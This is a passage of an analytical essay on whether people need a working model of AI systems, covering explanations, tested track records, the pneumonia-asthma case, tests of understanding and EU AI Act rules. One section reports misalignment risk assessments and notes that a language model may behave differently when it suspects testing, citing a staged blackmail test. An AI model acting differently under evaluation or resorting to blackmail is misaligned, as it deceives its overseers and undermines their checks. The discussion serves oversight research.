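Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the procedures also made people accept fewer correct suggestions. An employer who wants staff to accept fewer wrong outputs may therefore have to let them override more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, as it did in the assembly-line game, where accepting a wrong verdict cost four times what accepting a right one earned.

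Deciding first has an advantage over waiting because a person needs an independent idea of the right answer to notice that a system is wrong, and it is easier to form one before seeing the system's answer. For example, a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia first may look at the X-ray only for signs of pneumonia. If the doctor has already written down "heart failure", they will notice the disagreement and have a reason to look at the heat map.

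### What explanations can add to a working model

People can learn how a system works from repeated explanations. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price each apartment before the model did. Those who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave prices closer to the ones it went on to predict, apparently because they had learned its formula. This partial knowledge helped them predict the model's outputs, but the main experiments show that it is not enough to predict errors. Participants who had learned the formula may even have adopted its mistake about bathrooms.

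People who can compare many explanations are best placed to find a model's errors from them. A clinician sees one heat map at a time while treating a patient, but a supervisor could collect 200, sort them by what they highlight, and compare the error rates. Suppose 30 of the maps highlight bone instead of lung. If the model was wrong in 12 of those cases (40%) and in 17 of the other 170 (10%), the supervisor has found a weakness that nobody could have seen from a single map.

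The supervisor should then test the suspicion, because the highlighting may be inaccurate, for example by comparing the model's results for patients who have similar lungs but different ages. If the pattern holds, the supervisor can warn clinicians about those patients and tell them to record their own diagnosis before looking at the model's.

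## Is a tested record enough without knowing the process?

A supervisor who suspects from heat maps that a model misjudges older patients still has to test the suspicion. If the test can answer the question, a hospital could perhaps skip the heat maps, test the system on several thousand patients and never ask how it works. This is a serious objection to expecting decision-makers to have a working model of the system, since doctors already prescribe many medicines based on test results without knowing how they work.

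### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. In outline, the argument is:

1. Explanations are worth demanding where people know the causes well. A structural engineer can explain from the loads and materials why a bridge will stand.
2. Medicine is often different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
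3. Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false.
4. In medicine, a careful test of whether something works is therefore often better evidence than an account of how it works.
5. The same goes for an AI system. If an opaque system is more accurate than a simple one, choosing the simple one harms patients.

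London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose an opaque system finds 92% of cancers and a readable one finds 88%. Among 1,000 people with cancer, the readable system would miss 40 more.

London wants more than a vendor's accuracy figure. Regulators would limit an AI system to the tasks it has passed tests on, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings, then compare it with usual care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

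### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue more generally that people can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results even when it takes too many steps for anyone to check them all in a lifetime. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs.

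Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine is a reason to expect another good one, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck:

P(next result is good | reliable process) > P(next result is good | last result was luck)

The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. But somebody needs grounds for calling it reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four for simulations:

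- verification, which checks that the software correctly solves the equations behind it, and validation, which compares its results with the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

They also require reasons to trust each of these methods, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

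*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the argument to medical AI, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms in general. Some of the support for the argument is weaker for neural networks than for simulations. Engineers know which equations an airflow simulation should solve, but nobody writes the rules that a neural network learns, so engineers can verify that the software runs the network correctly but not that the network has learned what they wanted. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they all learned from the same records, as a set of pneumonia models did.

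### Why asthma seemed to protect people

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

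The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below average. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

An ordinary test would not expose the danger. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for these patients matches the records exactly, and it also matches new records from any hospital that treats asthma the same way. But if a hospital sends these patients home because of that prediction, they lose the intensive care that kept their risk at 5%, and 20% of them die.

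The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they never examined the rule inside it. Logistic regression had learned the same rule, and they could correct it by changing one weight. They also knew ways to fix how the network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they couldn't tell what else in the network needed fixing, so they rejected it and chose logistic regression for patients instead.

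Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a method whose models people can read as a set of graphs. In simplified form:

risk score = baseline + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* is a graph that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each *fᵢⱼ* does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor who sees that the graph for asthma slopes the wrong way can redraw or remove it.

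The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns, and had found the asthma problem partly by luck. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, suggests that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because it wasn't in the readable rules.

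London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to judge who could safely go without that care. Caruana (2022), in the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the original model is correct for an insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

They disagree about what would prevent the misuse. London would require a trial of the system in its intended use. The 1990s researchers hoped to run one, but they rejected the neural network because they feared for the patients who would take part. A trial might have revealed the asthma problem through patients' deaths, whereas the researchers found it beforehand by reading the rules.

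A decision-maker who knew that the records described patients after treatment could also have anticipated the problem without examining any model, by asking which groups get unusually intensive care. Caruana and colleagues ask this about pregnant women, who might also look safer in the records than they would be at home. Asking this requires some knowledge of the process, but only of what the system predicts and where its data came from.

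### Is there a price for readability?

London's argument is strongest if readable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that they are in 2019, at least for data in which each field already means something, such as age or number of past offences. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal history predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula.

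Rudin also objects to keeping a black box and adding a separate explanation. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, but any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and users can't easily tell when. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well.

Caruana and colleagues found that a readable model could predict about as well as less readable ones on hospital records. On the pneumonia data, their readable model had an AUROC of 0.858, while two less readable methods had 0.846 and 0.849. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.783, and the best opaque method scored 0.784. But the readable model for that task had more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor could read the main reasons for one patient's score but could hardly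 read the whole model.

The choice is harder for photographs and ordinary language. No short list of readable rules can summarise contracts for an insurer as well as a language model does. Rudin's proposal is most useful to a buyer of a scoring system, who can ask the vendor to show how much accuracy a readable version would lose. If it would lose none, London has no reason to object to using it.

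*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that a readable system may still be worth choosing when it is less accurate, because doctors may be more willing to use it. Suppose doctors in the cancer example find 80% of cancers unaided, and would use the opaque system for half their patients but the readable one for 90%. They would then find 86% of cancers with the opaque system and 87.2% with the readable one. But this advantage depends on doctors remaining reluctant to use the opaque system. If their reluctance is algorithm aversion, showing them good trial results might save more patients than giving them a weaker system.

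### Which part of the process, and for whom?

Someone who asks how a system works may want to know any of several things. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of what happened on a particular run. A person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, someone could trace every step of a neural network's run and still not know the general rule.

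| What someone might know | Example | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm: the rules that turn inputs into outputs | Robodebt spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights | Adopters and regulators, before the system affects anyone |
| The code: how a program carries out those rules | Two astronomy programs implemented the same model but contained errors in their calculations | Engineers and auditors whom the adopter hires |
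| The run: what happened in this case, with this data and equipment | The oxygen field was blank, or the search found an old staff handbook | The person acting on the output, and a supervisor investigating a mistake |

(Creel calls these functional, structural and run transparency. The first is not the same as functional knowledge.)

Creel accepts that a record of success matters, but points out that scientists often have no independent way to check a computer's results, so they have to look for faults in the process. The astronomy programs are a mixed example, because researchers exposed the errors by comparing the two sets of results, but had to examine how each program did its calculations to bring the results into close agreement.

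Most people who act on AI outputs have no use for the code. A claims handler, for example, would find it far more useful to have a record of the run that shows details such as which documents the assistant received and which version produced the answer. A vendor can supply this record even for a language model that nobody can fully explain, so the model being a black box is a poor excuse for withholding it.

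The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that when scientists use an opaque model to understand something in the world, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the opacity itself. Doctors have independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque neural network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what they understand. A network that sorted photographs of faces by sexual orientation was also opaque, but it had no comparable evidence behind it. It might have picked up grooming or the style of the photographs rather than the biological cause that its developers proposed.

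The pneumonia project fits Sullivan's view fairly well. The rule about asthma was readable, but someone who knew no medicine might have taken it as a discovery. Understanding what it meant required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. Yet without a readable rule, people might not have thought to ask about asthma, so looking inside a system can also show which link needs evidence.

Adopters and regulators can use Sullivan's idea most directly, by asking a vendor what evidence besides the model's accuracy connects its inputs to the outcome. A supervisor can ask whether that connection still holds locally. A doctor can apply the idea to one patient, for example by recognising that a low risk score came from treatment given to past patients but not to this one.

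### A good record that may not last

The argument from reliability is weaker for language models and AI agents, because developers replace them often and people are unsure how to test them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One of its supporting claims is that the record of earlier Anthropic models suggests severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

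In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

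A record without a catastrophe looks the same whether the models would not cause one or could not. If they could not, the record is weak evidence about a more capable successor, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5, one of the models covered by Anthropic's Risk Report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to much more private information, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

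The doubt about detection matters as much as the doubt about capabilities. If *b* is the chance of a serious problem before testing, *s* is the chance that the tests would find it, and the tests raise no false alarms, then:

chance of a problem after a clean result = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *b*)

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a system has a problem. If the tests would find 95% of problems, a clean result reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If they would find only 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. A board told that testing found nothing therefore needs to know how likely the tests were to detect a problem. One way to find out is to plant a known problem and see whether the tests detect it, as researchers do to check interpretability tools.

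Unlike an espresso machine, a language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, as in the staged blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies report results on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. In such cases, information about the training process affects how much the record is worth, but it can't replace the record, given the present limits of interpretability.

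### When a record is enough

A tested record is most convincing when conditions are stable, people soon learn whether each output was right, and there are many similar cases. All three are true of a machine that reads addresses on parcels, but less so of most systems that cause concern.

| System | Do conditions stay the same? | Do people soon learn of errors? | Are there many similar cases? | Is a record enough? |
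|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address reader for parcels | Mostly | Yes, when parcels go astray | Millions | Yes, with spot checks |
| Sepsis alert | Not if patients, record-keeping or the version change | Partly, because treatment can hide what would have happened | Thousands | Only a recent, local record of the same version |
| Pneumonia score used to send patients home | No, because using the score changes their care | Yes, but perhaps through deaths | Many, but treated as usual | No |
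| AI agent with wide access to a company's computers | No, because new versions arrive often | Not always | Few serious failures | No |

Even a long record can leave the rate of serious failures uncertain. A system that has handled 1,000 cases without a serious failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, since a system with that rate would have no serious failures in 1,000 cases about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). For an insurer with 200,000 claims a year, that rate would mean about 600 serious failures a year.

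Averages can also hide where the harm comes from. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions with AI coding agents. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. Two statistical curves fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. A company could therefore have a record of 25,400 sessions and still not know which loss to plan for.

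London's comparison with medicines works better for the parcel reader than for the agent. A lithium tablet has the same active ingredient from one year to the next, while a vendor can replace an AI model overnight. London asks for continued checks, but somebody still has to decide when an old result no longer applies. That decision takes some knowledge of the process, such as which fields in the record the system reads.

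London is right that evidence of good results should come first, and that a hospital shouldn't give up accuracy just to get a formula it can read. But a test record only covers the question the testers asked and the conditions they tested in. A doctor using a well-tested system may need to know only its limits. The buyer has to know what it predicts, whose data it learned from and what would change its behaviour, and could write a contract that requires a new test for any new version, patient group or use.

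## How can understanding be tested and taught?

People are poor judges of how well they understand a machine, so asking buyers and doctors whether they know a system's limits is the easiest test but an unreliable one.

### Why asking people doesn't work

Rozenblit and Keil exposed the illusion of explanatory depth by having people explain things they thought they understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

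1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

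People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. The question "How does this work?" can also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Likewise, a nurse who claims to understand how a sepsis alert works may mean only that they know what to do when it sounds.

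Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had seen explanations of an AI's outputs. Participants played private lenders, and an AI predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. A table of 16 loan requests showed how much each detail, such as the number of dependents, had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. They explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the AI made its predictions, answered eight questions about what the AI would predict for new borrowers, and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 along the way.

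| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people with a moderator got 2.85 of the eight questions right and people online got 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

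Writing an account significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present. Online participants had spent less than half as long on the explanations, and their ratings hardly changed until they saw their test results. Taking the test didn't lower either group's confidence. A course that tests staff but never shows them their marked answers may therefore leave them as overconfident as before.

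The test was hard, though. In six of the questions, people had to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five bands. A rating of 4 meant only that they thought they knew which details mattered most, so someone could rightly choose a 4 and still do badly. Part of the final drop may therefore come from disappointment with the score.

Executives may be no better than other people at judging their own understanding. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) ran three studies with 607 people, giving participants power or measuring how powerful they felt. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on how much they overestimated their own understanding.

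Asking people whether an explanation was clear doesn't test whether they understood the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as how far users feel that they understand the system, and treats their actual understanding as a separate thing to measure. The two can differ. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but misjudged what those explanations left out. A hospital that chooses a training course based on feedback forms could therefore pick the one that leaves out the most.

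### Four kinds of test

A tester can ask people to state facts, explain something in their own words, or make predictions. The table applies each kind of question to the sepsis model that treats a blank oxygen field as room air.

| Test | Example | How someone could pass without a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual quiz | What does the model assume if the oxygen field is blank? | By memorising the answer |
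| Account in one's own words | Describe how the model arrives at a score. | By repeating phrases from the course |
| Predicting the output for a new case | Will this patient's score trigger an alert? | By judging how ill the patient is and assuming the model agrees |
| Predicting how a change affects the output | If the nurse now records that this patient is on oxygen, will the score rise, fall or stay the same? | By guessing, since there are only three answers |

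Researchers call the third test forward simulation and the fourth counterfactual simulation.

How well a quiz tests understanding depends on its questions. Allison Chen and colleagues tested what people had learned from their video about how language models work. One question asked how the models generate text, and the wrong answers included copying text and using search engines. That question would have exposed Steven Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a "super search engine". Another asked for the name of the mechanism that models use to understand context, which is "attention", but a lawyer could know that term and still file cases that a model had invented.

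*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) compared people's descriptions of an algorithm with their predictions of what it would do. Each of 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. They practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, first with feedback and then without it. They also described what they thought the algorithm did, and the researchers scored each description from 0 (no match with the real algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

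People whose descriptions completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly. But only 133 people wrote descriptions that scored 2 or 3, and about 8% of all participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly with a description that scored 0 or 1. For instance, when the algorithm ranked posts by likes, many people mentioned retweets or views, which usually rise along with likes.

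Those participants predicted well, so they would pass a prediction test but fail a test of their own explanations. Their idea would still lead them to a wrong prediction for a post with many retweets and few likes. A good test therefore includes cases where the right idea and the common wrong ones lead to different predictions. Changing one input at a time is a simple way to create such cases.

### An early measurement

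Prediction tests are easy to design badly. If the explanation states the output, people can simply copy it. If the model is usually right, people can score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests to avoid both problems. In their forward tests, they kept the explained examples separate from the test cases and used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs.

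The study tested 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation and then with one.

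Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which estimates how much each input counted, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. Explanations that showed a similar past example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points from an average of 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and on average one in 20 will look significant by chance. Most estimates also had a margin of error of around 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed modest benefits.

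The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether their next prediction would be right. A combination of several explanations was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions.

An explanation can be true and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one example, a model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and according to one explanation, that word was enough for a positive result. This didn't tell people what the model would do without the word. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the model classified the review as negative. Students got only 7 of 13 predictions right after seeing explanations.

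### Predicting what a language model will do

In tests with language models, explanations have raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, which could be due to chance in such a small study.

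The volunteers did worst when the altered question changed a basic assumption, such as by asking what would happen if a country had a president instead of a king. They were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Explanations sometimes led people away from a correct prediction. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous.

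The task also matters. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suggest that this kind of test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A model probably summarises different articles in similar ways, but its reason for suggesting one medicine may reveal little about what it would suggest for another illness.

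Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers now often use language models to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanations. Models may also benefit more from explanations than people do. Hong and Roth found that explanations improved the accuracy of two language models' predictions by averages of about 30 and 15 points, but people's by only 2. The comparison is rough, because people saw only some of GPT-4's explanations, while the language models also saw those of two other systems.

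Even language models don't always benefit from another model's explanations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models predicted another model's behaviour no better with its ordinary explanations than without them. Training that model to explain itself helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A vendor who has tested explanations only on other models has not shown that the explanations will help a buyer's staff.

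### How to score the answers

Someone who oversees a system often needs to predict whether an output will be right more than they need to predict the output itself. Predictions of whether an output will be right are hard to score because most systems are right most of the time.

Suppose an insurer's system is right in 90 of 100 past claims. One claims handler predicts that every output is right. Another has learned something about where the system fails, and correctly predicts 81 of the 90 right outputs and 6 of the 10 errors.

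| | Always predicts "right" | Knows some weak spots |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs foreseen | 90 of 90 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Errors foreseen | 0 of 10 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Predictions correct | 90% | 87% |
| Average of the two hit rates | 50% | 75% |

By the usual score, the handler who knows nothing about the system wins. Averaging the two hit rates puts them in the right order:

score = ½ × (right outputs foreseen / all right outputs + errors foreseen / all errors)

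Anyone who ignores the cases gets 50% on average, whether they always predict "right", always predict "wrong" or toss a coin. The second handler's knowledge also has practical value, because rechecking the 15 claims for which that handler predicted "wrong" would catch 6 errors, compared with an average of 1.5 from rechecking 15 claims at random.

But ten errors are too few for a precise result. Someone who foresees 6 of 10 could have a true rate from about 26% to 88%. A better test would include more of the system's known errors, perhaps 50 errors and 50 correct outputs. Trainers should then tell staff that errors are more common in the test than at work. Otherwise, staff may expect half of the system's outputs at work to be wrong and override too many.

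It also helps to compare how often people predict that the system will be right with how often it is right. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%.

### Practice with feedback

The scoring problem arises in real experiments too. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether practice helps people predict the answers of an image classifier that sorted photographs into baseball and not baseball. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on 6 in every 20. The 149 online participants predicted its answers for three rounds of 20 photographs and saw the real answer after each one. In the last two rounds, one group also saw the four photographs that the classifier treated as most similar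 to the current one.

| Average correct out of 20 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Similar photographs added after round 1 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Practice alone helped only a little, and adding the similar photographs helped more. Even so, only one group in one round scored higher than someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right. The participants may still have learned something, just as the handler with 87% knew more than the one with 90%. To tell whether they did, we would need to know what share of the classifier's errors they predicted and, separately, what share of its right answers.

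The similar photographs also made participants worse at judging for themselves whether a photograph was about baseball. Those who saw the similar photographs had been right 98.9% of the time in round 1, but fell to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two rounds, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photographs as the classifier did. This is a serious problem for oversight, and another reason to have people write down their own answer first.

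Practice works much better when the system follows an idea that people already have. Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions:

- they can think of the concept it uses
- they can hold that concept in mind as a single idea
- they and the algorithm apply it in the same way

After the same kind of practice, people predicted 85% of rankings correctly for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. The complexity of the computation mattered much less. People did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, but badly when a simple formula ranked them by the share of commas in their punctuation, because few people would think of commas.

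A trainer can tell people about the commas rather than wait for them to guess. But if a system combines several measures in a complicated way, a longer course may not help staff predict its outputs, and they may need warnings about particular cases instead.

### Teaching regions of strength and weakness

Onboarding means training people on a system before they start to use it. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues proposed a method that searches past cases for groups of similar cases in which people would rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, and people learn the descriptions during onboarding. The researchers tested the method on spotting traffic lights in photographs and on answering questions, and reported that it can make people and AI more accurate together.

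The warnings about woodpeckers and short hotel reviews that Cabrera and colleagues tested appeared on the screen with each case, but people who learn about weak spots in advance have to remember them. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples even until the next stage of the test. A short list of weak spots may be suitable for a course, but a long one is probably better shown on the screen with each case.

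To find out whether a course works, an employer can use the experimental design that Davis and colleagues recommend for testing explanations. Everyone does the same task with the same AI, but only a randomly chosen group gets the extra help, which here is the course. Davis and colleagues also advise measuring how well the AI does alone, since it may do better than both groups.

Most of these experiments tested students, volunteers or online workers during the training or soon after it. They don't show whether a radiologist or a claims handler would learn as much, or still remember it three months later. An employer can check by testing staff again after a few months, with new cases so that they can't rely on remembered answers.

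Staff also need a new test whenever the system changes, because an update can change which cases it gets wrong. Suppose the insurer's new version is right in 95 of the same 100 claims. It gets all 15 claims that the second handler marked as doubtful right, and its 5 errors are all among the other 85. If the handler makes the same predictions as before, 80 of them are correct, only slightly fewer than the earlier 87. But the handler has predicted none of the 5 errors and 80 of the 95 right outputs, so the average of the two hit rates falls from 75% to 42%. If the insurer repeated the old test with the old version's outputs, the handler would still score 75%.

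## What do laws and official rules require, and of whom?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates providers (mainly companies that develop AI systems) and deployers (organisations that use them). It calls for general awareness among people who work with any AI system, and for something close to a working mental model of the system among people who oversee a "high-risk" one, such as a system for hiring or credit scoring. Only the first of these requirements applies so far. An insurer that tests whether its staff can predict a system's errors, and repeats the test after every update, does more than European law requires.

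### A duty to teach, but to no particular level

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this text on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

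The lawmakers explain in the preamble that they acted because organisations had reported that a strict duty did not suit all of them, and data suggested that it burdened small companies in particular. The new article also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish practical examples of how to comply.

The new text shifts the question for a regulator from whether staff had learned enough to what the organisation did to teach them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the old text already required only an organisation's best efforts.

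According to the National Law Review, the Commission's May 2025 advice on what to teach staff began with what AI is, how it works and which systems the organisation uses, then covered what staff need to know about the risks of those systems. The Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". This advice predates the amendment, but Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance on the new text, still recommends a general understanding of AI and attention to the risks of the particular system. It requires no certificate or standard course, but advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed.

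A law firm would have trouble defending a staff lecture on the history of AI that never mentions invented citations. The lecture is a measure, and an attendance list can prove it took place, but Article 4 also requires organisations to consider the context in which staff use AI. If a lawyer learned about invented citations and then forgot, that alone would not put the firm in breach.

Velasco, Pal and Schneider (*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, 2026) found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 asks for. They point out that companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, while the law concerns whether people understand how it fails. Most tests of AI literacy are also meant for students and the general public rather than for people at work. The old standard of a "sufficient level" was therefore hard to enforce. Dropping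 it probably did little harm in the short run, but it removed one reason for employers to find out what their staff had learned.

### What overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do

The requirements for high-risk systems are much more specific. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

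- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

This describes much of a working model, since nobody can recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect. But the provider only has to make understanding possible, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires the deployer in turn to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

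Neither article defines how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) calls this an unsolved problem and says compliance will probably be difficult to test. For example, an inspector might accept a certificate showing that a hospital's nurses attended training, or might require the hospital to show that they can recognise cases the system gets wrong.

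Overseers can't understand a system's limits unless the vendor discloses them. *Article 13*, from the same Commission text, lists what the instructions for a high-risk system must contain. The table applies some of these requirements to a sepsis model like Epic's, assuming a vendor sold one in the EU as a high-risk system.

| What the instructions must cover | What a hospital might learn about the sepsis model |
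|---|---|
| Tested accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that affect it | Its AUROC under a stated definition of sepsis, and that scores are unstable before the first blood count |
| Results for specific groups, "when appropriate" | How well it works for cancer patients |
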